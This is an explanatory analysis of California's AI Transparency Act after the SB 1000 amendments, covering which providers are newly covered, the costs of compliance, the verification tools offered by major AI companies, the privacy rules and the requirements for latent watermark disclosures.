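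Becker celebrated the old law taking effect while asking colleagues to rewrite it. His office's release, which gave the starting date as August 1, called it "the beginning of a quiet revolution" and mentioned SB 1000 only at the end, as a way to keep the law current. At a news conference on August 3, he explained that the pending bill would extend the Act to generative AI products of any size. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that he compared the hidden information to a "nutrition list" of what had gone into a piece of content. David Evan Harris, a policy expert at CITED, appeared beside him, although CITED had asked for changes to SB 1000. Harris said that California and the European Union were acting while Washington was "abdicating responsibility". Meta and Google did not answer when the reporter asked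 whether they were complying.

From August 2, a large provider, such as a company whose image generator had five million monthly users, had to offer a manifest disclosure, even though a bill with no registered opposition would probably abolish the duty within weeks. The company could build the feature or wait and risk a penalty of $5,000 for each day of violation. SB 1000 later reduced this risk by ending certain lawsuits filed before September 30 over conduct that the new text allows.

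The old rules did not apply to a generator with 50,000 monthly users, so its developer had no duties on September 29. Because SB 1000 has no general transition period, the developer had to provide latent disclosures and a verification tool the next day. Anyone following the bill had known since February that the user threshold might be removed, but small developers who did not follow California legislation had no time to prepare.

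### The response after the signing

SB 1000 became law on the same day as new limits on AI in the workplace. Newsom's September 30 announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), begins with the workplace limits and summarizes the changes to the AI Transparency Act in one line, a promise to "ensure Californians can identify AI-generated material". The Act cannot guarantee this, because files can lose their marks. The workplace laws also led the news coverage, as in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

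SB 1000 seems to have drawn little public comment in October and November beyond legal advice to companies. Morrison Foerster published a client alert on October 1, the day after the signing. The firm warned businesses that had never been subject to the Act to check whether it now covered them. It told those already complying that they would have to revisit many of the measures the old rules had required only weeks earlier.

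## A small image generator: who is covered without the user threshold

Suppose two people run a website where anyone can type a description and get a picture. They trained the image model themselves, and about 20,000 people use the site each month. The Act began to cover them on September 30, 2026, although nothing about their company had changed.

The difference comes from eight words that SB 1000 deleted from the definition of covered provider. The table compares the old definition, which the law firm Orrick reproduces, with the final text on CalMatters.

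| Part of the definition | Until September 29 | From September 30 | Does the company meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | "a person that creates, codes, or otherwise produces" | Same | Yes, it built the system |
| What | "a generative artificial intelligence system" | Same | Yes, the system makes new images |
| Size | "over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users" | Deleted | No, it has 20,000 |
| Where | "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state" | Same | Yes, anyone in California can open the site |

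The old threshold was high and hard to apply. It did not specify a period, so a site with 700,000 visitors one month and 1.2 million the next might have moved in and out of the Act. Visitors counted even if they generated nothing or were outside California. A software engineer guessed in an August blog post, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, that the old Act covered "maybe a dozen companies", all with compliance departments and C2PA already in place. Even if that guess is several times too low, most of the people who now have duties under the Act had none before.

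### Why the Legislature removed the threshold

In April, the staff of the Senate's privacy committee wrote that the change would extend the marking duty to people who download and modify open-source systems. Under the old law, if someone downloaded a popular image model, deleted the step that adds the mark and offered the result on a website with 5,000 visitors a month, the site was too small to make that person a covered provider. The Act could restrict that person only indirectly, through the original developer's license.

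This is a good reason to cover modified systems, but it doesn't explain why the law should cover the two-person company, which built its own system. The Legislature could have covered altered versions of large systems and exempted other small generators. The change also doesn't cover a person who modifies a model at home and posts only the pictures, because nobody else can use that system.

The other reason was Becker's argument that marking costs little compared with developing a model. It appears in the Senate's versions of his written statement but not in the Assembly's, and he gave no figures. The comparison makes sense for a company that spent heavily to train a model from scratch, but much less for the people Senate staff most wanted the law to reach, who download a free model and adjust it over a weekend, because their systems cost almost nothing to develop.

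### What compliance costs a small company

Software is the cheapest part. Developers can get free code for creating and checking C2PA records, as Shanley (2026), in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, explains. (An SDK, or software development kit, is a package of ready-made code.)

The company also needs a certificate to sign its records. In the spring of 2026, the certificate seller SSL.com began giving away a basic one. It is valid for a year and comes with 2,500 trusted timestamps, according to the product page *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*. SSL.com's chief executive, Leo Grove, gives a figure of up to 10,000 timestamps in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*.

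Either allowance is small for an image generator. If each of the 20,000 users makes one picture a month, the site produces 240,000 pictures a year. The free timestamps would cover about 1 percent of them, or about 4 percent using Grove's figure. The company would have to get the remaining timestamps elsewhere, or accept that most of its records would stop being valid when the certificate expired.

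The larger cost is time. SSL.com gives the free certificate only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance program, and its guide *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* describes the steps. The two founders would have to:

- sign a legal agreement with C2PA;
- show that their software formats records and handles certificates correctly;
- write a security document on how they generate and store signing keys and prevent misuse.

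SSL.com would then check the company, including its business registration. Two competent engineers can probably manage all this, but a hobbyist without a registered business might not get a certificate. The options for getting one also narrowed shortly before the law's coverage expanded. Until the end of 2025, developers could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to have it added to an interim list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. Since January 2026, a conforming product has needed a certificate from an authority on C2PA's list.

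After passing, the company still has to renew certificates, protect its keys and keep up with changes to the standard. Shanley emphasizes this continuing work, and Grove worries that the cost of conformance could shut out small teams. Both write for companies that sell signing services, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but the conformance requirements are real.

But the Act may not require any of this, because it refers only to industry standards in general and mentions neither C2PA nor the conformance program. The statute doesn't require a trusted signer, so the founders could use the free code with a certificate from outside the trust list, though checking software could report their records as valid but not trusted. If courts accept this cheaper route, Becker's claim about cost holds up fairly well even for small companies. The marks would be less useful to the public,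 however, since a stranger would have less reason to believe the name in them.

Free watermarking code is also available, such as Adobe's open-source TrustMark, but a watermark's short identifier would have to lead to a fuller record on a "permanent internet website". Two founders can't easily promise that their website will outlive their company. Embedding the full record in each picture instead avoids that problem and adds little to their hosting bill. They can also send users to a suitable third-party verification tool instead of running their own.

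### Harder cases

SB 1000 left the rest of the definition unchanged, and the Act does not define "produces" or "publicly accessible". This mattered little when the threshold was a million users, since a service of that size is plainly public and its maker is usually easy to identify. Without the threshold, whether the maker of a small generator is covered depends in many cases on what those words mean.

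Suppose a hobbyist painter downloads an open image model, trains it further on her own watercolors and posts the new weights for anyone to use. The Act has no exception for unpaid work. The engineer's blog post concludes that every duty in the Act applies to such a person, and the Senate staff's explanation supports that reading. So does an argument from the code-sharing site GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which opposed the bill's licensing rules. They argued that the rules were unnecessary because the law already directly covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems.

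The Act seems to treat offering a model's weights as offering the system, because it says hosting platforms may not "make available" certain GenAI systems, and those platforms only offer code or weights for download. The painter might still object that weights are only numbers and generate nothing until somebody runs them. Her objection is stronger if she posts only a small add-on file that works solely with somebody else's model.

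The wording is also unclear about a model that someone posted in 2023 and then abandoned. The system is still publicly accessible, but the definition uses the present tense, referring to a person who "creates" or "produces" it. A court could read those verbs as covering whoever made the system, regardless of when. The creator could remove the files to be safe, though copies may remain on other sites.

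Many hobbyists may first notice the law when they try to upload a model. The blog post predicts that hosts will respond to their 2027 duties by filtering models, blocking access from certain places or requiring uploaders to attest that their models comply.

An image generator sold only to businesses, such as advertising agencies, may still be publicly accessible. If any business can open an account online with a credit card, the system probably is publicly accessible, because a sole trader is a member of the public. If the company installs the generator on a few clients' private servers under negotiated contracts, it probably isn't. The Act gives no rule for the many arrangements in between, such as a product that requires a sales call but is available to nearly anyone who asks.

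According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, TechNet asked in June for an exemption for business-to-business uses. It argued that providers would otherwise "face potential liability for content generated by downstream customers" that they neither knew about nor controlled. The final text has no such exemption.

TechNet's argument is weaker than it sounds. The Act makes a provider liable only for failing to meet duties such as marking a picture, not for what the picture shows, and software can add a mark without anyone knowing its content. The concern is more reasonable where a customer runs the system on its own machines and can switch the marking off. It is hard to infer much from the missing exemption, because the Legislature may have wanted to cover business tools or may have thought that "publicly accessible" already excluded private ones.

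A developer whose chatbot produces only text is a covered provider but has nothing to mark, because the marking duty leaves out text. Read literally, the act still requires the developer to offer a tool for checking images, video and audio that the chatbot cannot make. Such a tool would never find anything, and it is hard to imagine a court penalizing a developer for not offering one.

SB 1000 also added a rule that could matter more. A covered provider may not make access to its GenAI system depend on personal information beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". The rule is not limited to images, video and audio. Nothing in the Act requires a chatbot service to collect email addresses or card numbers, so a service that demands either before opening an account seems to break the rule. The rule would also affect the two-person image company. The text contains no exception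 for ordinary accounts or paid subscriptions, though lawmakers almost certainly did not mean to ban them.

Suppose a greeting-card app sends each customer's request to a large AI company's model and displays the picture that comes back. On one reading, the AI company produces the GenAI system and the app's developer uses it under license. On another, the whole app is a GenAI system, since it takes an input and generates an image, and the developer coded it. The Act defines AI as a "system" and does not distinguish between a model and the product around it.

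The first reading fits the Act better if the developer leaves the model unchanged. The Act has separate rules for third-party licensees, which would make little sense if every licensee with a public app were also the system's producer. A developer who retrains the model or removes its marking step looks more like a producer, and may be both a licensee and a covered provider. The two-person company's status would therefore be much less certain if its founders had rented a model instead of training one.

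**A foreign service.** A website run from Berlin is covered if people in California can use it. The definition does not mention the provider's nationality, the location of its servers or efforts to attract Californian customers. Large foreign services were already covered on this basis. Without the user threshold, a small site would be too, even if it had one Californian visitor a month or none, as long as Californians could use it. The provider can leave the Act's scope by blocking visitors from California. The text does not address whether a blocked site still counts as accessible if people can reach it by disguising their location. Whether California could collect a penalty from a small company in Berlin is a separate question.

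### Video games, but no longer television and movies

Some products are outside the Act altogether. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces the entertainment exemption to the video game industry's concerns about SB 942. The exemption went well beyond games, covering any product, service, website or app that provided exclusively "non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie, or interactive experiences". The Act never defined "interactive experiences", and almost any website could claim to provide one.

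Becker's February draft reduced the exemption to video game systems "incapable of producing highly realistic videos or images". In March he added a definition of these as images that a reasonable person could confuse with reality. Under both drafts, the exemption depended on what a game could produce, not what it normally showed. A fantasy game with cartoon figures would have qualified, but a war game with lifelike graphics might not have, even if its players never tried to deceive anyone.

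Becker restored the 2024 exemption in June and cut it back again in August, this time without the realism test. The final exemption covers anything that "provides exclusively non-user-generated videogames". It is narrower than the 2024 version because it leaves out the other media, but broader than the February and March drafts because it includes photorealistic games. A player could record a lifelike battle scene from an exempt game and post it as news footage, and the Act would not have required the game to mark the scene.

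The word "exclusively" also limits the exemption. A game in which players build and share their own levels does not qualify, and neither does a service that offers both games and movies. It is less clear whether a game qualifies if its AI generates a new character from a player's typed request, because the Act does not specify whether the player or the software counts as generating the character.

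Until September 29, a streaming service that offered only professionally made films and series was exempt. Morrison Foerster lists the narrowing of this exemption among the reasons that businesses previously outside the Act may now have to comply. But a streaming service that loses the exemption is a covered provider only if it produces a GenAI system that the public can access.

Suppose the service's studio uses its own video generator to create backgrounds for a drama. Millions of people watch the drama, but only the studio's staff can use the generator. Whether the Act applies depends on who can access the system, not who sees its output, so the service has no duty to mark the drama, even after losing the exemption.

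The result changes if the service lets subscribers describe an alternative ending and generates it for them. Anyone can subscribe, so the generator is probably publicly accessible, and the new endings need marks. The old exemption might not have applied here either, because subscribers would have helped generate the content.

The hardest case is a feature that works without a request, such as software that makes a personalized trailer for each viewer or dubs a film into the viewer's language with a synthetic voice. The 2024 exemption probably covered this, since viewers contributed nothing. Coverage now depends on whether viewers who receive output made for them, but cannot give the system instructions, have access to it. The service could argue that they only watch a video. The state could reply that the system responds to each viewer who presses play. The statute doesn't clearly support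 either side, so a cautious service would mark the trailers and the dubbed soundtracks.

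## Checking a picture: the disclosure verification tool

A stranger texts a reporter in Los Angeles the picture of the flooded subway station and claims to have taken it that morning. The reporter suspects it is AI-generated. Section 22757.2 of the Act gives her a way to check, but only one company at a time. Every covered provider, whether OpenAI or the two-person company with 20,000 users, must offer a free disclosure verification tool.

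### What the tool has to do

The final text on CalMatters sets six criteria. The tool has to:

- let users assess whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, video or recording;
- output any system provenance data detected in the file, such as which system made it;
- leave out personal information, unless the person concerned has consented;
- be publicly accessible;
- let users upload a file or provide a web address;
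- support an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other software can send requests, so that people can use the tool without visiting the provider's website.

The first criterion excludes minor modifications made by the AI system, not edits people make afterwards. If someone used a provider's system only to crop a genuine photograph, the tool need not reveal that. But if the system generated the subway picture and somebody later cropped it in another program, the tool should still help the reporter find out that the system created it.

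The second criterion covers "any" system provenance data, not only the provider's own. A tool that finds a rival's C2PA record in the picture has to show it. But the duty is limited to data that the tool detects, so a provider can avoid showing rivals' records by building a tool that looks only for its own marks.

It is unclear whether a tool must accept both files and web addresses. "Upload content or provide" an address could leave the choice to the user or to the provider. The first reading seems more natural because the sentence is about what the tool allows a user to do.

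The original law let providers limit access to the tool in response to demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of their AI system, and SB 1000 also lets them do so to prevent malicious misuse of the tool. Someone who wants to remove a watermark could upload one altered copy after another until the tool finds nothing, and a cap on the number of checks would slow this down. A cap meant only to save money has no basis in the text, which could matter to a small company paying for its own servers.

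Providers must also collect feedback on how well the tool works and use relevant feedback in "any attempt" to improve it. If the tool misses a picture that the reporter knows is AI-generated, she can tell the provider. But the Act sets no deadline for a response and does not require the provider to try to improve the tool.

### Why "AI detection tool" was the wrong name

The new name changes what people should expect from the tool more than what developers have to build. The first criterion is the same in the old text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, except for the words on minor modifications. The Assembly committee's June analysis lists the new name without explaining it.

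The tool's old name seemed to describe a general detector like NVIDIA's Synthetic Video Detector. That product looks for statistical traces of AI generation, scores each frame and is not limited to particular generators, according to a European Broadcasting Union guide for journalists (EBU Spotlight, 2026). The Act has never required a detector like this, and someone who expects one may take "nothing found" to mean "not AI".

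In 2024, OpenAI previewed a statistical detector for images from its own generator. The public tool it launched in May 2026 looks for C2PA records and watermarks instead, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

The statute still requires the tool to determine whether a system "was" the source of the content, not whether the file contains a mark. Marks can only partly establish the source.

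### What a positive result supports

Suppose the reporter uploads the subway picture to OpenAI's tool, which finds a watermark. According to OpenAI's help page, this means one of its products likely processed the file. The watermark alone does not show whether the product generated the whole scene or edited a photograph, and it does not identify who used the product or why.

This is still useful because the stranger claimed to have taken the picture that morning, and the reporter can now ask why it went through an AI system. She cannot yet report that the flood is fake, because the stranger may have used AI to sharpen a real photograph, or someone may have run a real photograph through the system to discredit it.

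She would learn more from a surviving C2PA record, such as whether the system created or altered the picture, and when. If the record dates the picture to last March, the stranger's story is false whether or not the flood was real.

### Why "no mark found" does not mean real

OpenAI lists several reasons why its tool may miss a file that its products did process:

- the file is older than OpenAI's marks;
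- it came from a product or in a format that the marks don't cover;
- somebody's software removed the metadata;
- cropping, compression or other changes damaged the watermark;
- an audio clip is too short or has changed too much.

OpenAI therefore draws no conclusion when it finds nothing. Google is less careful. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Google's Gemini app, tells users that if the app detects no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image. But the same page says a watermark can become undetectable after many alterations. EBU Spotlight found that Google's system failed on a photograph of a screen showing an image made with Google's AI.

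Reuters tested how cropping affects a similar tool from Meta, as Vyas and Davis (2026) reported in July in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. The reporters generated 40 images with Meta's Muse Image and checked the originals and copies cropped by different amounts, according to *Gyerekjáték átverni a Meta MI-felismerőjét*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. The tool recognized all the originals. After cropping, it failed in more than half the cases, according to Sarwar (2026) in *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse Image AI*. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the watermark. Forty images are too few for a precise error rate, but cropping is one of the most common things people do to a picture before sharing it.

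The reporter learns little about whether the subway picture is real when Meta's tool finds no mark. As a rough example, suppose she first gives the picture a 40 percent chance of being real, a 30 percent chance of coming from Meta's generator and a 30 percent chance of coming from another one. The picture looks cropped, and Meta's tool finds nothing. If the tool misses half of Meta's cropped images, the chance that the picture is real rises only to 47 percent. Even if the tool never missed, the chance would rise only to 57 percent, because the picture could still have come from another generator.

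It is hard to say whether a tool that fails this often complies with the Act. Unlike the marking duty, the duty to offer a tool is not limited to what is technically feasible. But the tool only has to let users "assess" where content came from, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy rate.

### How many tools she might have to try

In early autumn 2026, the reporter would have needed four tools to look for marks from Google, OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian institute that studies automated decision-making, criticized this fragmentation and noted researchers' calls for a unified system.

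On October 7, a week after Governor Newsom signed SB 1000, Google opened its SynthID Detector to users worldwide. It had previously been limited to selected testers. SynthID is Google's invisible watermark, which other companies have adopted. The detector recognizes SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

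The reporter can now cover the best-known generators with about four checks: Google's detector, Meta's tool, ByteDance's tool and a viewer for C2PA records. These checks don't cover the small generators that SB 1000 brought under the Act. If 200 of them each used a private watermark and each check took two minutes, she would need almost seven hours, assuming she could find all the tools. The public registry that Senator Becker dropped from SB 942 would have helped her find them.

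The problem is mostly with watermarks. C2PA records already share a format, so one viewer can read them whether they come from a large company or a hobbyist. The reporter has to guess whose watermark to look for only after a screenshot or an upload has removed the record. A shared watermark detector would help most at that point. Its drawback is that a method for removing one widely used watermark would work against every company that had adopted it. EBU Spotlight reports that people already offer tools they claim can remove SynthID.

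With the API criterion, a newsroom could also build a page that sends each suspicious picture to every provider's tool at once. OpenAI's API is free within usage limits. Newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for higher limits, but commercial verification services cannot, which makes it harder for a company to build such a page for everyone.

### Using somebody else's tool

SB 1000 lets a covered provider direct users to a third-party tool instead of running its own. The outside tool must:

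- comply with the whole of Section 22757.2;
- be compatible with the latent disclosures in the provider's content;
- be clearly and conspicuously accessible through the user interface of the provider's AI system.

The first condition puts the risk on the provider. If the outside tool's operator starts charging for checks or closes the API, the two-person company no longer complies, although it has changed nothing. The company would be wise to get a contract or have a second tool ready.

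Compatibility depends on the kind of mark. A company that embeds C2PA records can choose among existing viewers, but a company with its own watermark needs someone willing to support that watermark.

The third condition helps people who use the generator, but not the reporter, who may never have opened it. It is also hard for the watercolor painter to meet, because she only posts model weights, which have no user interface. A link on the download page may be the closest she can get. Oddly, the Act does not require a provider to display its own tool this prominently.

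Google Cloud's documentation already directs people who want to check the signed records in its AI images and videos to the Content Credentials website. A sentence in technical documentation would probably not satisfy the third condition, but it shows that even a company with its own detector finds a shared viewer convenient.

### Three tools from late 2026

Of the three tools below, the first looks only for watermarks, the second for watermarks and records from one company, and the third mainly for C2PA records from any company.

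| | Google's SynthID Detector | OpenAI's verification page | Adobe's Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks it reads | SynthID watermarks from Google and partner companies | SynthID watermarks and C2PA records from OpenAI | C2PA records from any company |
| Files | Images, video, audio | Images, audio, PDFs | Images, video, audio, PDFs |
| Access | Login with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Public website | Public website |
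| How to submit a file | Upload | Upload | Upload or web address |
| Use by other software | Separate API, limited to selected partners in May | Free API with usage limits | Links that open an online file in the tool |

**Google.** Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* invites anyone to use the detector, which can also highlight the parts of a picture that contain the watermark. This would help the reporter if someone had added AI-generated water to a photo of a real station. The API is a weaker point because in May Google was previewing it to partners such as Shutterstock and Canva, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026). An API open only to chosen companies would not let an ordinary user check a picture without going to Google's website.

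Google's Gemini app also checks images, reading both C2PA records and Google's own watermarks. Users must sign in and can check about 10 images in 24 hours, which is few for a newsroom on election night. The app doesn't read records stored outside the file, and it may reject records from products that aren't on C2PA's conformance list. It could reject the two-person company's records for that reason.

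**OpenAI's** tool comes closest to meeting the statutory list for images and audio, because it reads both kinds of mark and has a public API. It cannot check video. OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora, but Sora clips still circulate, and journalists have tried uploading screenshots from them instead.

**Adobe's Inspect tool** shows who signed a record and when, the software used and the edits made beforehand, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the inspect tool on Adobe Content Authenticity (Beta)*. If the signer is not on C2PA's trust list, it displays "Unrecognized". It can also check a picture from a web address, but only if the site hosting the picture allows it, so a link to a social media post may fail. If the subway picture has lost its record, the reporter can search Adobe's online store for one by fingerprint or watermark. Adobe can recover only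 records kept in that store, so the picture may have had a record even if the search finds nothing.

### Personal information

SB 1000 rewrote the privacy rules for the tool. FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* reproduces the old limits on collecting and keeping data.

| Subject | Until September 29 | From September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool may show | No personal provenance data, though this term excluded information within a digital signature | No personal information, unless the person has consented after a notice |
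| Data about the tool's users | No collecting or keeping, except contact details from people who gave feedback and agreed to be contacted | No collecting, using, keeping, selling or sharing beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply; contact with people who opt in remains allowed |
| Uploaded files | No keeping them longer than necessary; no keeping personal provenance data from them | The "strictly necessary" rule, but only for personal information in them |
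| Conditions for access | No separate rule | No demand for personal information beyond what is "strictly necessary" |

The new rules are mostly stricter, with two exceptions. The old law banned almost all collection of personal information from the tool's users, while the new one allows collection that is strictly necessary for compliance. The old law also limited how long a provider could keep any uploaded file. The new limit apparently covers only files that contain personal information, so a provider could keep a picture of an empty station indefinitely, but not one showing a recognizable passenger.

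**Consent to show a name.** An illustrator who uses an image generator may want her name in the picture's record. The verification tool may show it only if she has expressly agreed, in plain language, to include that information. Beforehand, a notice must tell her what the tool may output, that the information becomes part of the file's "permanent digital footprint" once she exports the picture, and that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation. Many of those copies will lose the record anyway.

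The rule is harder to apply to a tool that reads other companies' records. Inspect can display links to a creator's social media accounts if the creator has connected them in Adobe's software. Adobe can find out what its own customers agreed to, but another company whose tool reads the same record can't easily find out whether the creator ever saw the required notice. The cautious choice is to hide the name, but the reporter would then lose a useful lead, because she could call a named creator.

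TechNet objected in June that the bill restricted the "limited operational data" that developers need to maintain and improve their tools and relied too heavily on user feedback. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the objection but did not answer it, and the August amendments did not change the bill's section on the tool.

TechNet has a point about the text. The Act doesn't require providers to improve their tools, so it is hard to argue that keeping personal information for that purpose is "strictly necessary" to comply. Pictures that a tool wrongly missed would be the most useful for finding its faults, and many show people's faces. Preventing misuse raises a similar difficulty, because to notice that one person is uploading hundreds of altered copies, a provider has to link the requests. It usually does this through an account or internet address, and California's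 general privacy law treats both as personal information. A court would probably allow linking requests for this purpose, since the Act expressly permits limits on access to prevent misuse.

But developers can do a lot without such data. They can count errors by file type, which identifies nobody, and they can crop their own generated images and test the results, as Reuters did. OpenAI says it does not store uploads unless the law requires it to, and Adobe's *Inspect Content Credentials* says that Inspect does not store them either. Two companies with working tools have therefore accepted at least part of the restriction.

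**Accounts.** The ban on demanding extra personal information is the rule that existing tools seem most likely to break. Google's detector once required an application, and Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* asked for the applicant's name, region, news publisher and work email address. Anyone can now use the detector, but only after logging in. Simons asked Google about checking files without an account, and a representative confirmed that an account was required.

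Google could argue that requiring an account is a reasonable limit on access, which the Act allows for preventing misuse. However, the ban has its own test of strict necessity and no exception for security. OpenAI's help page does not mention needing an account for its website check, which suggests that a provider can manage without one. Google could also send people without accounts to a C2PA viewer, but this would not help the reporter once the picture had lost its record and kept only the watermark.

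## Marking a generated video: the latent disclosure

The reporter's verification tools can find a mark only if a provider put one in the file. Section 22757.3 of the Act sets out what the mark must contain and how durable it must be. Suppose that on November 12, 2026, someone asks a video generator owned by Harbor Video, an invented company, for a 15-second clip of water pouring down the steps of a subway station, with a garbled announcement over the loudspeakers. Anyone in California can use the generator, so Harbor has to mark the clip, which counts as a combination of video and audio.

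### The record in the file

Under the final text on CalMatters, the latent disclosure has to convey five pieces of information, either directly or through a link. A record for the clip might look like this:

| Required information | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Name of the covered provider | Harbor Video, Inc. |
| Name and version information of the GenAI system | Harbor Motion, release 4.2 |
| Time and date of creation or alteration | November 12, 2026, 18:42:07 UTC |
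| Unique identifier | 7f3a-91c2-e05b-44d8 |
| Whether the system created or altered the content | Created |

From 2029, the record must also show whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology.

Until June, the bill required a version number. It now requires "version information," a more flexible term that helps a company that updates its model every few days without numbering each update. A release date would probably be enough.

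The Act does not specify what the unique identifier has to identify. A random string for each clip is the safest choice. Harbor could look the string up in its logs and find the request that produced the clip, but a stranger who read the string would learn nothing about the user. If Harbor used the customer's account number instead, the identifier would probably count as personal information, and the verification tool could not display it without the customer's consent.

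The last entry in the sample record is new. In the February and March drafts, the disclosure had to convey whether the content was "generated or modified by artificial intelligence". Since only an AI system would add the mark, the answer would always have been yes. The final wording most naturally means that the record must say whether the content was created or altered. This is more useful to the reporter, because "altered" suggests that there is earlier footage she could look for.

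Some clips don't fit either "created" or "altered" well. If the user uploads a real photograph of the station and Harbor's system adds moving water, nearly every frame is new, but the station is real. "Created" would make it clearer that the flood never happened, but "altered" would better indicate that the clip started from a photograph. The Act defines neither verb, so Harbor has to choose. It could also add an explanation, since the five entries are a minimum.

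The entries don't include the user's identity, the prompt or which part of the clip AI changed. A clip whose record reads "altered" could therefore be a real interview in which AI replaced the speaker's words or only the wallpaper.

### How long the mark has to last

The disclosure also has to meet three criteria that concern its quality:

- it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with";
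- the provider's own verification tool must be able to work with it;
- it must follow, or work with, widely recognized industry standards.

The original Act mentioned only removing a mark, and SB 1000 added tampering with one. Removing Harbor's mark leaves a clip of unknown origin. Tampering could give viewers false information, for example if someone changed the date or attached a genuine Harbor mark to footage that Harbor's system never touched. The addition makes sense because the public is meant to rely on what the marks contain.

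The first criterion is extremely demanding if read literally, since Becker conceded that some marks could not yet withstand compression or forgery. In practice, it therefore depends on the section's opening words, "To the extent it is technically feasible".

Those words also mean that the standard changes as technology improves. If a more durable video watermark becomes available in 2028, a provider still using its 2026 method may no longer be doing everything feasible. The Legislature's findings support this reading, because they call for provenance information that survives common transformations "to the extent technically feasible over time". The Act has no safe harbor for a method that met the standard when the provider adopted it.

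### What SB 1000 changed in the duty

The old wording appears as struck-out text in the drafts that CalMatters reproduces. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) also summarizes it.

| Subject | Until September 29 | From September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Content to mark | AI-generated content "created by" the system | Any image, video or audio that the system created or altered, except by minor modification |
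| Limit on the information | What is "technically feasible and reasonable" | What is technically feasible |
| Limit on durability | What is technically feasible | Same |
| Limit on everything else in the duty | None | What is technically feasible |
| Verification tool | Mark must be detectable by it | Mark must be compatible with it |
| Standards | "Consistent with widely accepted industry standards" | "Compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards" |

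**Altered content.** Suppose a user uploads a real video of a city council meeting and asks Harbor's system to remove a protester. Before SB 1000, Harbor could have argued that the video needed no mark because its system had not created it and it was not "AI-generated". The old list of required information weakened that argument by referring to the system that "created or altered" the content, but the sentence imposing the duty mentioned only creation. The June amendments settled the question by adding "or altered" to that sentence and deleting "AI-generated". This may be the most valuable change in the section, because a convincing deception often needs only a small edit to real footage.

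**Feasibility.** The old law required a latent disclosure in all AI-generated image, video and audio content, even when that wasn't feasible. Feasibility limited only how much the disclosure had to convey and how hard it had to be to remove. SB 1000 moved the feasibility limit to the start of the section, where it applies to everything that follows. Morrison Foerster lists the limit both as a change and as something that stayed the same, but it is new for the basic duty to include a disclosure.

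A provider can now argue that it could not mark a particular file. The argument will rarely succeed for an ordinary video, since software can both attach a signed record and watermark the pixels. It is more plausible for a half-second sound effect, which may be too short to hold a watermark, or for speech that a system streams live. Even then, the phrase "to the extent" implies that the provider must comply as far as it can. If Harbor cannot put a watermark in the sound effect but can attach a record to the file, it has to attach the record.

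Removing "and reasonable" hurts providers. Under the old text, a company could admit that it could include a piece of information and still argue that the effort was out of proportion. The new wording gives no basis for that argument, and the change came just as the Act began to cover small developers, who had the most use for it. The word "technically" points to what the technology can do rather than what a company can afford, which weakens any argument from small developers that a method is not feasible for them because of its cost. It is less clear whether a court would look at the best technology available anywhere or at what a two-person company could reasonably be expected to know about and install.

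Because the Act no longer defines "latent" or "manifest", a provider could argue that a faint logo in the corner of a video is latent because most viewers overlook it. The ordinary meaning of the word and the contrast between manifest and latent information in the findings both count against this argument. The logo would also have to convey all five entries, perhaps through a link to a web page. A provider can avoid this argument by using a mark that nobody can see or hear.

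### Which edits are minor

Some edits by an AI system do not trigger the marking duty. SB 1000 lists eight kinds of "minor modification":

- changes to brightness, contrast or color;
- sharpening;
- saturating;
- file resizing;
- scaling;
- cropping;
- file format conversions;
- denoising and removal of background noise in audio.

Without such a list, a phone app that used a generative model to brighten a birthday video would have to mark the video, and people would learn very little from a mark that appeared on nearly every recording.

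The exception concerns only footage that the system alters rather than creates. If the user crops the generated flood clip with Harbor's own editing tool, the cropped version still needs a mark, because Harbor's system created the footage. If the user crops a real video with the same tool, the result needs no mark. If the user crops either video in a program without generative AI, the Act places no duty on that program's maker, even if the program discards an existing mark.

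The table applies the list to real footage that someone edits with an AI system.

| Edit | On the list? | Does the result need a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping a wide shot to fit a phone screen | Yes | No |
| Making the picture taller by inventing more ceiling and floor | No | Yes |
| Giving the whole clip warmer colors | Yes | No |
| Turning a red traffic light green | Yes, read literally | Probably not |
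| Removing a bystander | No | Yes |
| Enlarging a blurry clip and filling in the missing detail | Arguably, as "scaling" | Unclear |
| Removing traffic noise from an interview | Yes | No |
| Shortening a two-minute interview to 20 seconds | Apparently not | Yes, read literally |

The list of minor alterations has no test for whether an edit changes the meaning of the footage. Changing the color of a traffic light could change who seems to be at fault in a crash, but it is still "a change to ... color". Cropping has the same problem, since someone can crop out the person who threw the first punch. The definition begins with "any of the following alterations", which leaves little room for judging each edit by its effect, though a court might hold that the word "minor" limits the list to harmless adjustments.

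**Object removal** is the easiest case, because no item on the list resembles it and the system has to generate whatever was behind the object. Even removing a trash can from a wedding video triggers the duty. The mark would read "altered", and the couple's friends might wonder what else had changed.

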